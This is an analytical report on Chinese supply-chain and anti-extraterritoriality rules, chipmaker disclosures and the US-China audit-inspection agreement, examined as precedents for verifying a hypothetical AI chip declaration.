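In April 2026 the State Council issued two sets of rules that depend more on who wants information and why than on how sensitive it is. Decree 834 covers surveys of Chinese supply chains and foreign measures that harm them. Decree 835 restricts help for foreign governments that apply their own laws to Chinese companies. Neither stops Beijing from agreeing to inspections of Chinese fabs, but both make it riskier for a fab to answer a foreign government on its own. MOFCOM had already barred people in China, in October 2025, from giving data to TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to identify their maker and manufacturing process.

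Both decrees are administrative regulations, so the State Council could amend them for an AI agreement without going to the legislature.

### Article 13 of Decree 834

Premier Li Qiang signed Decree 834 on 31 March 2026, and it took effect when the government published it on 7 April. Article 13 applies to anyone, Chinese or foreign, who breaks Chinese rules by conducting "investigations or information collection activities related to industrial and supply chains" inside China, according to the translation in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a commentary by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The authorities must deal with offenders "in accordance with the law", but the article sets no penalty of its own and does not define information collection.

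All five items of the sample declaration are information about an industrial chain, a term that normally covers the stages from research and raw materials through manufacturing to sales. The dispute is over what else must be wrong for the article to apply.

Zhong Lun summarises Article 13 as a "ban on unauthorized audits" and sees it as a direct response to the supplier audits that American and European laws require, for example on forced labour. The American law firm Steptoe calls it a cross-reference to existing data and security law that creates no new prohibition, but says factory audits and supplier questionnaires will get closer scrutiny. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* also finds no new prohibition. It suspects that the main target is spying disguised as commercial research, but considers it unclear whether the wording could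 also cover routine audits. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) expects Article 13 to cover unapproved audits done to comply with the American law against forced labour in Xinjiang, but probably not ordinary due diligence for a transaction.

The text of Article 13 supports Steptoe's reading, because a survey that breaks no other rule does not break the article. Zhong Lun's own precedent also supports it, since China took countermeasures against an American data firm accused of collecting sensitive information on Xinjiang in 2023, three years before the article existed. But this reading offers little reassurance to people who conduct surveys, because the licensing rules behind the Mintz fine are already broad. The Justice Ministry's explanation of the decree also mentions breaches of "relevant state provisions", a loose category that Zhong Lun's translation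 of the article omits. It could include official documents that a foreign researcher has never seen.

Sidley's *China's New Supply Chain Security Regulations* lists production-capacity assessments and facility audits among the activities that now need more careful planning. These closely resemble the first and last items of the declaration. The purpose of a survey may also matter, because Sidley expects the authorities to tolerate a neutral question about one transaction more readily than a China-focused investigation that serves a foreign restriction.

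A Justice Ministry official said that China had rules on emergencies, export controls and countermeasures but no specific legislation on supply-chain security, and that Article 13 responded to illegal information collection. The official gave no examples and did not mention audits, so the explanation does not settle the argument.

The same official linked Article 13 to Article 12, which requires companies and research institutes to keep their core technologies and related data "safe and controllable". A fab manager who did not want to show test results to an inspector could cite that duty. But Article 5 commits the state to international cooperation on supply chains and to helping write international rules, which Chinese negotiators could cite if they wanted an agreement.

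### Whether chips are a key sector

Article 7 requires ministries to draw up and update a list of key sectors. They had not designated any when Sidley wrote in June 2026. Sidley expects the list to include integrated circuits, because the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan give them priority. Steptoe gives batteries, renewable energy, graphite, lithium and rare earths as examples, based on recent export controls and enforcement. Sidley's expectation seems sound for advanced chips, since foreign governments already restrict the equipment needed to make them.

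A listing would not affect Article 13, which covers every sector, but it could make installed capacity harder to declare, because Article 10 requires ministries to build reserves of goods and production capacity in key sectors. If MIIT told the invented fab to keep its 2,500 idle wafer starts ready for an emergency, the first two items of the declaration would reveal the size of a state reserve, which an official could classify or treat as important data. Article 11 also lets the State Council organise production in a crisis, so the fab's output might suddenly rise for a reason its managers could not explain to an inspector.

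### The June 2026 investigation rules

On 24 June MOFCOM published *商务部公告2026年第24号 公布《产业链供应链安全调查工作办法》* (2026), which sets out in 22 articles how it will investigate harm to China's supply chains. The table summarises the main provisions.

| Target | Conduct | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states and international organisations | Breaking international law by discriminating against China's supply chains, or by harming them or helping others to do so | Trade restrictions, special fees, sanctions on those involved |
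| Foreign companies and individuals | Breaking normal market principles by cutting off trade, discriminating or acting in other ways that cause or threaten substantial harm | Bans on trade, investment, dealings with people in China, entry and residence |
| Companies and individuals in China | Failing to carry out the measures above | Exclusion from public procurement; limits on trade, data exports and travel |

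Collecting information is not a named ground for an investigation. But "other acts" is an open category, and MOFCOM may consider the effect on data and information when it assesses harm. If an analyst's estimate of Chinese chip output led Washington to tighten export controls, a Chinese chipmaker could send MOFCOM evidence and ask it to open a case against the analyst's firm.

Investigators can question the parties, copy documents, send questionnaires, order technical appraisals and visit sites. Article 10 lets them conduct on-site inquiries in another country unless that country objects. The Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC warns that MOFCOM might treat an objection as a refusal to cooperate and so decide the case on the facts it already has. Article 10 still gives countries the right to refuse inspectors, and Beijing would certainly insist on the same right for its own fabs.

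The rules name international organisations, so an AI inspectorate could become a target. If the inspectorate limited only Chinese production, MOFCOM might call the limit discriminatory. If China had accepted the limit in a treaty, MOFCOM would struggle to call it a breach of international law, although the two sides could still disagree about how the inspectorate applied it. MOFCOM can hold consultations during an investigation and end the case once the parties agree on a solution.

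In August 2026, MOFCOM opened an investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software. According to Global Times' *China launches first national security investigation in foreign trade* (2026), MOFCOM used the Foreign Trade Law, so the case is not a precedent for the June rules.

### Decree 835 and demands from foreign governments

Decree 835 took effect on 13 April 2026, after a dispute with the European Union over access to Chinese company records. It concerns "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", cases where a foreign state applies its law beyond its borders in a way that breaches international law and harms China or its companies.

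The Ministry of Justice leads in identifying such measures. Under Article 6 of the bilingual text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), it considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate link to the conduct, and whether China's interests suffer. No organisation or individual may then "implement or assist in implementing" the measure. The ministry does not have to announce its finding, which could leave a company unsure whether a particular demand is affected.

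Suppose an American export-control agency demanded the hypothetical fab's wafer logs and threatened to cut off its supply of spare parts if it refused. If the Ministry of Justice had identified that demand as improper, the fab could not comply without an exemption. An engineer who copied the logs for the agency could also be breaking the rule.

To get an exemption, the fab would have to apply to the Ministry of Justice, explain why it had to comply, and specify which records it wanted to hand over. The decision goes through an interdepartmental "working mechanism", and any approval covers only a defined scope. Foreign companies cannot apply, but Debevoise thinks their Chinese subsidiaries can. How often officials will grant exemptions is unclear, and Sidley describes the procedure as untested.

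Officials can order a person or company to stop carrying out an improper measure. Anyone who disobeys risks fines, exclusion from public procurement, and limits on data exports and travel. Officials can also put foreigners who carry out or promote such measures on a new Malicious Entity List, which can lead to entry bans and frozen assets, among other consequences. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can also sue. When Steptoe wrote about the decree, it knew of no measure that the ministry had formally identified. Reed Smith reports that MOFCOM later issued its first blocking order against US sanctions.

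Decree 835 covers measures by foreign states and does not mention international organisations in its main prohibition. A demand from an international inspectorate would therefore fall outside the literal text, unless the inspectorate was plainly enforcing one country's law. Under Article 4, if China and another state both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, they may settle the matter by treaty, through diplomats or between the responsible agencies. An AI agreement could use that provision to specify who may demand what from a fab.

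An exemption would probably not replace other permits. According to Debevoise, more specific Chinese laws prevail over the decree in the fields they govern. A fab would still need approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law to send data to a foreign enforcement agency.

### TechInsights on the Unreliable Entity List

The Unreliable Entity List is older than both decrees. An interdepartmental body based in MOFCOM can list foreign companies that endanger China's security or discriminate against Chinese firms. The first additions, in 2023, were two American arms makers. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, the body considers the danger to China, the damage to Chinese companies and whether the foreign firm followed accepted trade rules. A listed company can apply for removal.

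On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM added 14 foreign entities, among them TechInsights and its branches. The announcement has three main parts:

1. The listed entities may not take part in imports or exports related to China.
2. They may not make new investments in China.
3. Organisations and individuals in China may not do business or cooperate with them and, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), may especially not send them data or provide them with "sensitive information".

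The third prohibition was unusual, since earlier listings had mostly restricted trade and investment, as CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025) notes. It is also much broader than the secrecy and data rules, because it applies regardless of how sensitive the data is. A fab that emailed TechInsights its installed capacity would break the ban even if the figure was neither secret nor important data. TechInsights could still read the figure in a published annual report, because that requires no cooperation from anyone in China.

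MOFCOM did not give a separate reason for each company. A spokesperson accused entities on the list of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. The last accusation fits TechInsights best. The firm helped reveal that Huawei had used the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to build its Ascend 910B processor despite American sanctions, which exposed TSMC to a possible fine of $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*.

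The timing also suggests a connection with Huawei. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) notes that the listing followed the firm's report on the newer Ascend 910C. MOFCOM's explanation does not mention Huawei, so the connection is an inference, though a strong one. If it is correct, TechInsights was punished for learning about Chinese chips by examining the products, which requires no source inside a fab.

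The October 2025 measure appears to still be in force. Two policy trackers, Global Trade Alert and Digital Policy Alert's *China*, list it as in force, and Global Trade Alert shows no revocation date. The trackers are not official registers, so anyone in China who wanted to work with TechInsights would need confirmation from MOFCOM. China relaxed some earlier listings after trade talks with the United States. It ended the restrictions on six American firms in August 2025 and suspended those on another 11 for a year from 10 November. Dechert traces all 17 to announcements in April 2025, six months before the TechInsights listing.

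TechInsights has continued to study Chinese hardware despite the ban. It was still analysing hardware from companies on the Pentagon's updated list of Chinese military companies, which includes SMIC and CXMT, in its *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026), published that June. The firm can still analyse products sold outside China, but Chinese engineers can no longer lawfully help it interpret its findings.

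### Agreed inspections, foreign demands and private analysis

If China had agreed to an inspection and issued the necessary approvals, the inspectors should not violate Article 13, because they would not be breaking any other rule. Steptoe also expects the authorities to be more accepting of due diligence under multilateral frameworks that China has joined. This reasoning applies to all five items of the sample declaration, including on-site access. It would also cover American inspectors if Beijing had accepted them in a treaty, since Decree 835 allows states to settle jurisdiction by treaty.

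The inspectorate would still have to choose its contractors carefully. If it wanted TechInsights to examine a sample chip from the invented fab, the listing would prohibit the fab from sending it. The listing could also prohibit an inspector in China from emailing test results to the firm, because it applies to individuals there as well as organisations. The agreement would need either an exception from MOFCOM or a laboratory that was not on the list.

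A foreign government that imposed an inspection without China's consent would be in a much weaker position. Its agents would need Chinese approval to question the fab, and Decree 835 could make answering them illegal even if the answer was harmless. For example, filling in the agency's form could count as assisting the inspection even if the fab only repeated the 12,500-wafer capacity from its annual report. Beijing could also impose trade restrictions on the country that demanded the inspection.

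A private firm can work outside China without permission from anyone there, but it risks losing its access to the country, as TechInsights did. Taking apart one of the hypothetical fab's chips could confirm the process generation and show the chip's size, from which an analyst could calculate that a wafer holds about 60 candidate chips. It could not show how many wafers the fab had started, or whether the fab had made 240,000 or 300,000 working chips that month.

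## What Chinese chipmakers already publish

Some Chinese chipmakers publish figures that come close to showing how many wafers their factories start, which inspectors cannot learn by taking a chip apart. SMIC and Hua Hong, China's two largest contract chipmakers, report their capacity use every quarter because their shares trade on stock exchanges. But SMIC's totals combine advanced and older processes, and securities rules let companies leave out secrets. The statistics authorities collect wafer output from every sizeable fab each month, but they are not allowed to share an individual company's figures.

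### SMIC's quarterly report

SMIC, whose shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, published its latest results, for July to September, on 12 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), SMIC could process 1,116,800 wafers a month, sold 3,033,700 in the quarter and used 97.3% of its capacity. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) gives sales of 2,869,500 wafers and a utilisation of 93.7% for the previous quarter.

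SMIC states these totals in eight-inch equivalents so it can add up wafers of different sizes. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of an eight-inch one, so the invented fab's capacity of 12,500 wafers a month would count as 28,125, or 2.5% of SMIC's total.

A plant that small is hard to spot in the company's figures. SMIC added about 111,000 eight-inch equivalents of monthly capacity during 2025, according to KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins*. That is almost four times the capacity of the invented fab, and the total does not show whether the new lines make AI processors or chips for washing machines. Rounding also matters, because a tenth of a percentage point of SMIC's quarterly capacity is about 1,490 large wafers, enough for some 45,000 working AI chips at the invented fab's yield.

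The published figures also do not agree as closely as the items in a declaration should. SMIC calculates utilisation by dividing the wafers it produced by its estimated capacity for the quarter. Three months at the reported capacity and utilisation would give about 3.26 million wafers, 7% more than it sold. Part of the gap may be wafers that SMIC finished in one quarter and sold in the next, and capacity was also growing during the period. An inspector would need counts of wafers started and finished, which SMIC does not publish.

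SMIC breaks down its revenue in several ways, but none isolates AI chips. By use, consumer electronics brought in 40.6% of wafer revenue, industry and cars 19.3%, computers and tablets 18.3%, smartphones 14.3%, and connected and wearable devices 7.5%. By region, China accounted for 90.8% of sales and the United States for 7.8%, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). At the press conference, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the strong quarter to "AI-related chips". The examples in Ma's report are power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, not the processors that an AI agreement would count.

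### How the process breakdown disappeared

SMIC used to publish more. In 2019 its quarterly reports still listed monthly capacity for each plant, and in early 2020 they reported separately the share of revenue from 14 nanometres, then its most advanced process. Later in 2020 SMIC combined that share with the one for 28 nanometres. From the first quarter of 2022 it broke down revenue by wafer size instead of process generation.

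The new split is much less informative because SMIC uses 300-millimetre wafers for mature processes as well as for 7 nanometres. Wafers of that size brought in 78.9% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *壹评级：中芯国际三季度业绩超预期，接近满产验证盈利弹性* (2026).

The United States had put SMIC on its trade blacklist in December 2020, with the tightest restrictions on equipment for the most advanced processes. SMIC probably made the last change to hide how well it was coping with these restrictions, but that does not explain why it merged the two shares earlier in 2020.

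### Hua Hong and CXMT

Hua Hong has less to hide because it makes mature chips. It still breaks down its revenue by process generation, and it has published a capacity of 94,500 wafers a month for its first 300-millimetre fab in Wuxi. The first item of the sample declaration is the same kind of figure, but Hua Hong's is for a real plant, seven times as large as the one in the sample.

Published utilisation figures show why an agreement would have to define capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, Hua Hong ran at nearly 103% and SMIC at about 94%, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). A factory can exceed 100% because its capacity is an estimate that depends on the mix of products and the time set aside for maintenance. At 103%, the hypothetical fab would start 12,875 wafers a month instead of 12,500, and the extra 375 would yield 11,250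 working chips.

CXMT, the memory-chip maker where the detained South Korean engineer once worked, applied for a Shanghai listing in December 2025. It reported in its prospectus that utilisation had risen from about 85% in 2022 to about 95% in the first half of 2025. Readers can work out output from a utilisation rate only if they also know the capacity. The securities regulator's prospectus rules therefore require companies to disclose the capacity, output and sales of their main products, though an applicant can seek permission to omit secrets.

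A listing applicant that wants to omit a state secret from its prospectus must provide written confirmation from the competent authority that the information is secret, and one that wants to omit a trade secret must justify the omission to the stock exchange. In both cases, someone outside the company checks the claim before investors see the prospectus.

### What a listed company may leave out

After listing, a company decides for itself whether to delay or waive a disclosure. The China Securities Regulatory Commission issued provisions on these decisions in March 2025, which took effect on 1 July that year and treat state secrets and trade secrets differently.

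| | State secrets | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Is withholding optional? | No, the company must not disclose them | Yes |
| What the company needs | Conclusive evidence that the information is secret | A risk of unfair competition, or of serious harm to the company or others |
| What happens after a leak | The duty of secrecy continues | The company must promptly disclose the information |

The category of state secrets is wider here than in the State Secrets Law. It includes anything whose disclosure could breach official secrecy rules or "management requirements". If MIIT told a listed chipmaker not to discuss its 7-nanometre output, the company could probably cite that instruction to withhold the figure, even if nobody had formally classified it.

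In a regular report, the company can replace a name with a code, combine several figures into one or remove the key details. The board secretary has to record each omission, the type of information left out and the internal review that approved the omission. For a trade secret, the record also covers the reasons and the people who know the information. The chairman signs the record, and the company keeps it for at least ten years. The company sends these records to the stock exchange and the regulator's local office within ten days of publishing each quarterly, half-year or annual report.

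Investors do not receive the records. They can see that "Customer A" is a code name, but they cannot tell from a total that it combines two production lines. The provisions require a public explanation when a company publishes a delayed announcement, but they do not appear to require the company to disclose that a regular report omits something.

If inspectors under an AI agreement compared a fab's declaration with its parent company's annual report, they could not tell whether a missing figure was secret, commercially sensitive or not required. The regulator's files would often give the reason, but China would have to agree to share them.

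Buyers' names are particularly easy to leave out. Annual report rules require a company to state how much of its sales went to its five largest customers combined, but generally only encourage it to name them. The invented fab's parent could lawfully report that two customers bought all its AI chips without naming the cloud company or the telecoms operator.

A fab whose owner has not sold shares or bonds to the public has no comparable duty. Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, is not listed; it publishes an annual report by choice, but does not state how many chips it makes or buys. Some of the production that matters most to an AI agreement may therefore never appear in a securities filing.

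### What the statistics authorities know

Unlisted fabs still have to report to the government, because China's industrial survey covers every industrial company with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, whoever owns it. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Statistics, in SMIC's home city, publishes its own edition of the forms, *工业统计报表制度* (2024).

Every month except January, companies report the output of their main products. The product list has one entry for wafers, divided into diameters of 12, 8, 6 and 4 inches, and another for finished, packaged chips, with lines for memory, logic and analogue chips. The invented fab would report 10,000 wafers in the 12-inch category. The company that packaged the 300,000 AI chips would report them as logic chips, in the same line as phone processors.

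Companies report production capacity on a separate annual form, but only for products on a fixed list. The list in the 2024 edition includes steel, cars, solar cells and colour televisions but not chips, so a fab would not report its capacity there. The National Bureau of Statistics kept the capacity form in its November 2025 edition.

The authorities could still estimate the fab's capacity fairly accurately. Each quarter, all large and medium-sized companies and some smaller ones estimate how much of their capacity they used. If the invented fab reported 80% while producing 10,000 wafers a month, a statistician could divide 10,000 by 0.8 to get a capacity of 12,500 wafers a month. An error of two percentage points in the manager's estimate would change the result by only about 300 wafers.

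The quarterly form, titled "production and business conditions", is more sensitive than its title suggests because it also includes a question about whether trade friction with the United States has affected the company. One of the possible answers is a shortage of imported parts.

But the survey's wafer entry does not include the process generation, and its product list does not include yield or the names of buyers. Military manufacturers in Shanghai report only their civilian and dual-use output to the city bureau, so wafers for purely military chips could be missing. Companies report as legal entities, so the output of two plants belonging to one company can appear as a single figure. MIIT may collect more detail through its own channels.

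Under the Shanghai rules, a listed company's public disclosures must also be subordinate, in both timing and content, to its reports to the government.

### From company returns to national totals

The National Bureau of Statistics publishes the survey's results monthly, quarterly and annually, but in a form of little use to an inspector. China made about 451 billion integrated circuits in 2024, most of them small and cheap. The invented fab's 3.6 million AI chips a year would be less than a thousandth of one per cent of that total.

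Utilisation figures are just as broad. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Fourth Quarter of 2025* gives 75.2% for manufacturing and separate rates for major industries, but chips fall into an industry category that also includes computers and phones.

The detailed returns stay inside the government. The National Data Bureau's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rules for a different official survey, reproduces the relevant articles of the Statistics Law. Article 8 requires companies to supply true, complete and timely data. Article 11 requires statisticians to protect any state secrets, work secrets and trade secrets they learn. Article 28 bans the release of identifiable returns, including data from which someone could infer who the respondent is. A return showing 10,000 large wafers a month from one district of Shanghai might identify the company to anyone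 who knew the industry, even without the fab's name.

Companies must also keep the original records and ledgers behind their returns. The ban does not cover a fab's own books, but the statistics bureau could not give an inspector its copy of a return to compare with those books.

### Which items are already public

The table compares the sample declaration with what Chinese companies publish and what the industrial survey collects.

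| Item | Public for at least one Chinese fab? | In the industrial survey? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Installed capacity | Yes, for Hua Hong's Wuxi fab; SMIC gives a company total | Not directly, but officials can estimate it |
| 2. Wafers started and finished, by process generation | No; SMIC gives total wafers sold, and Hua Hong gives revenue by process | Monthly output by wafer diameter, without the process |
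| 3. Yield | No regular figure from SMIC or Hua Hong | No |
| 4. Finished AI chips, by product and buyer | No; contract chipmakers mainly sell wafers | Packaged chips by broad type, without buyers |
| 5. On-site access to production records | No; auditors see some records but do not publish them | Companies must keep records behind their returns |

Annual reports from listed companies that design AI chips could fill part of the fourth row. Cambricon, for example, outsources manufacturing and sells the finished chips. The annual-report rules call for manufacturers to disclose the output, sales and stock of their main products, so a designer's report can contain more information about finished chips than the report of the fab that made them. It might still not identify the fab or the buyers.

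The precedent for disclosing capacity comes from a fab that makes mature chips, and an official could reasonably refuse to extend it to a 7-nanometre plant. SMIC's old reports are a better argument for disclosure. In early 2020 SMIC told investors what share of its revenue came from its most advanced process then in production, even though the State Secrets Law already covered economic development and technology. Officials may have classified such figures since then, but they could also decide to release them again.

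## The dispute over Chinese audit papers, and how it was settled

For almost twenty years American regulators could not properly inspect the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York, because China restricted access to the auditors' files on grounds of secrecy and national security. In August 2022 the two countries agreed on how to open the files, and that December the American regulator reported full access. This is the closest precedent for a chip declaration, because a foreign government's inspectors saw Chinese business records that had been closed under secrecy rules, and China did not have to amend a statute to allow it.

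### Why the files were closed

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Every firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB and accept its inspections, wherever the firm is based. The inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and the evidence it found, and interview the staff who did the work, but they do not repeat the audit. The PCAOB reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

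In October 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules on secrecy and archives for Chinese companies that list overseas. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (2022) explains that a foreign regulator had to notify the CSRC and get Chinese approval before inspecting anything on the mainland. Chinese regulators then had to lead the inspection, or the foreign regulator had to rely on their results, so the PCAOB could not form its own judgement.

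China put a similar barrier into a statute when it amended the Securities Law in December 2019. Han Kun Law Offices' *柳暗花明* (2022) sets out Article 177, which allows the CSRC to cooperate with foreign securities regulators but forbids those regulators to investigate or collect evidence directly in China. The article also bars anyone from giving foreigners documents related to securities business without the consent of the CSRC and the other responsible authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law added another approval requirement in 2021.

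All these rules allowed disclosure with official consent. Yi Huiman, then head of the CSRC, said in June 2020 that China had never banned companies from giving audit papers to overseas regulators, according to Caixin Global's *China urges frank dialogue on cross border audit reviews* (2020). That was formally true, but the PCAOB had tried for more than a decade to get the consent it needed, without success.

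### From the auditors to the stock exchange

The SEC first pursued the auditors. In December 2012 it began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and BDO, which had refused to hand over audit papers on Chinese companies under investigation for possible fraud. The firms said they would be punished under Chinese law if they complied. In January 2014 an administrative judge ordered a six-month ban on the four largest. He had little sympathy for them because they had registered with the PCAOB knowing that the two countries' laws conflicted. They appealed, so the ban did not take effect. In February 2015 they settled for $500,000 each and accepted a procedure for future requests. By then the SEC was receiving some papers through the CSRC.

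Meanwhile the regulators had been negotiating. In October 2012 a PCAOB delegation watched the CSRC inspect one of the large audit firms. In May 2013 the two sides agreed on a memorandum under which China would supply audit papers that contained no state secrets. It covered enforcement cases, not regular inspections, and let China decide what was secret.

The two sides tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm in 2016. According to Winston & Strawn, the PCAOB could not finish because the Chinese authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, saying they contained sensitive information or state secrets. Han Kun describes the underlying disagreement as one of sovereignty. The PCAOB wanted to enter China and inspect firms alone or jointly, while China wanted it to rely entirely on Chinese supervision. In August 2020 the CSRC sent the PCAOB its fourth proposal for joint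 inspections, according to the State Council of China.

Congress then shifted the penalty for a refusal to the companies being audited. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law on 18 December 2020. If a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting an audit firm for three years in a row, the SEC would have to ban American trading in the shares of the companies that used that firm. The PCAOB made its first finding against China in December 2021, so the bans could have begun in 2024.

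The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) estimates that about 200 Chinese companies, together worth about $1.3 trillion, were trading in the United States at the time. By 22 August 2022 the SEC had put 159 of them on its list of companies at risk, and on 26 August China signed an auditing agreement with the United States.

### The August 2022 agreement, term by term

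The PCAOB signed the agreement, a Statement of Protocol, with the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance. The SEC has not published the text, reportedly because China asked it not to, so its terms are known mainly from the two sides' public statements. The American column below draws on the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 26 August and on SEC statements that Han Kun and Winston & Strawn summarise. The Chinese column comes from the CSRC's answers to journalists.

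| Term | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing firms and files | The PCAOB decides alone, without consulting the Chinese authorities | The two sides discuss inspection plans beforehand |
| Redaction | Inspectors see complete papers, but can only view certain "restricted data" in private | Special procedures protect personal information and some other data |
| Obtaining papers | The PCAOB may keep what it needs, including restricted data | American regulators receive the papers through Chinese regulators |
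| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to everyone who worked on an audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Later use | The PCAOB may pass everything to the SEC, which may use it for any of its purposes | Oversight applies to audit firms, not to the companies they audit |
| Reciprocity | Not among the main terms the PCAOB announced | Each side may inspect firms in the other's territory |

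Most of these are differences of emphasis. The PCAOB could choose a file on its own and then ask the CSRC to fetch it. Inspectors could have "direct access" to an accountant with a Chinese official in the room, although the accountant might speak less freely. But the PCAOB's discretion would mean little if Chinese officials could use the advance discussions to steer inspectors away from a sensitive company, a possibility the Congressional Research Service raised shortly after the signing.

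The two sides' accounts of how the papers could later be used are harder to reconcile. Winston & Strawn notes that the SEC could in theory use them against a listed company, although the CSRC insisted that only the auditors were subject to oversight. According to the American account, China accepted that a foreign regulator could pass even restricted data to an enforcement agency. This weakens one objection to the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, under which a technical body would pass Chinese declarations to Washington, because China has already accepted something similar for files it considered manageable.

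The role of Chinese officials also solved a legal problem for the accountants, because an audit firm gave its files to the CSRC, its own regulator inside China, and the CSRC then made the disclosure abroad. China Daily's *China, US regulators make big step in resolving audit dispute* (2022) reports that Chinese officials described this route as a way to protect information security while strengthening supervision.

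Hong Kong was useful for a similar reason. The city has its own securities law, so inspectors working there avoided Article 177's ban on investigating directly on the mainland. Strict mainland quarantine rules were probably a factor too. The Congressional Research Service lists the use of Hong Kong as a Chinese requirement and warns that it would limit the inspectors' access, since China could control which mainland files reached them. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022), the agreement also covered Hong Kong audit firms that stored their papers on the mainland.

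### Eight audits in nine weeks

The PCAOB tested the agreement from September to November 2022. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks and chose two firms to inspect, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), dated 15 December, says that the firms and the Chinese authorities had no influence over the choice and learned of it only after the agreement was signed.

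The inspectors initially picked five audits, three at one firm and two at the other. They then added two more, one at each firm, where the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. They chose an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. The additions show that the inspectors could follow up what they found and were not confined to an agreed list.

The inspectors read thousands of pages. To test whether the Chinese authorities would hand over documents on time, the PCAOB requested one batch halfway through the inspections and another at the end, and the authorities met both deadlines. The PCAOB reported that nobody withheld or redacted anything it had requested. The CSRC also arranged for the witnesses in the PCAOB's separate investigations to testify, and the PCAOB finished taking their testimony on 11 November, as planned.

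On 15 December the PCAOB cancelled its 2021 findings against China. It added that it could make a new finding if China obstructed it again, without waiting for the next annual review.

This is good evidence that China kept its side of the agreement in 2022. The PCAOB could have found that China was not complying, and members of Congress were watching for leniency. However, eight audits are a small sample from about 200 companies, although the PCAOB says they included kinds that China had previously closed to it, such as audits of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. Outsiders also cannot check the PCAOB's conclusion against the agreement, because its text is unpublished.

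Some of the most sensitive companies were already leaving the American market. In May 2022 an SEC official, YJ Fischer, had suggested that companies too sensitive to comply could leave so that the others could stay, according to Li Shoushuang (2022), a partner at the law firm Dacheng. In August, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

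The inspections also had consequences for the auditors. In May 2023 the PCAOB reported significant deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had inspected. That November it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a combined $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

### The new secrecy rules of February 2023

The CSRC published a draft to replace the 2009 secrecy rules in April 2022, while it was still negotiating with the PCAOB. It issued the final version on 24 February 2023 with the Ministry of Finance, the secrecy administration and the archives administration, and the new rules took effect on 31 March. The first inspection therefore took place under the 2009 rules. Official consent and the use of Hong Kong were enough to make it possible.

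The new rules dropped the requirement that Chinese regulators lead inspections on the mainland or that foreign regulators rely on Chinese results. Foreign regulators must now work through a cooperation mechanism, under which the Chinese authorities provide the necessary assistance. Companies and audit firms still need official consent to cooperate. Working papers produced on the mainland must stay there unless the authorities approve their transfer abroad.

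The main safeguard now comes earlier, when the company gives information to its auditor. A company that wants to show an auditor state secrets or a government body's work secrets must first get approval from the responsible authority and report this to the secrecy administration. It must also give the auditor a written statement on how it has handled sensitive material. The rules expressly cover companies that list through an offshore parent, as many Chinese internet companies do.

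Companies therefore have a strong incentive to keep secrets out of the audit file. If they succeed, Chinese officials can show the whole file to an American inspector without redactions. A CSRC official said of the 2022 agreement that working papers "generally do not contain state secrets". Winston & Strawn was less sure about large state-owned companies in strategic industries, whose papers might indirectly reveal national plans.

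This method has a drawback for investors. A company could withhold an awkward contract from its auditor by calling it secret, and an inspector would not find it even by reading the complete audit file later. A good auditor should notice a large gap and refuse to approve the accounts, but might miss a small one.

The CSRC used its existing powers under Article 177 and, with the other agencies, rewrote the more restrictive lower-level rules without changing any statute.

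### Access and pressure since 2023

At the end of December 2022, after the first inspection, Congress kept up the pressure by shortening the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The PCAOB does not appear to have made a new finding of obstruction against China since then.

By October 2026 the inspectors were also working in Shanghai. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched them there during a four-day visit, the first to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). On 14 October he met the head of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. Yicai reports that they discussed how to continue the cooperation, while Caixin notes that the American side still considered complete access essential.

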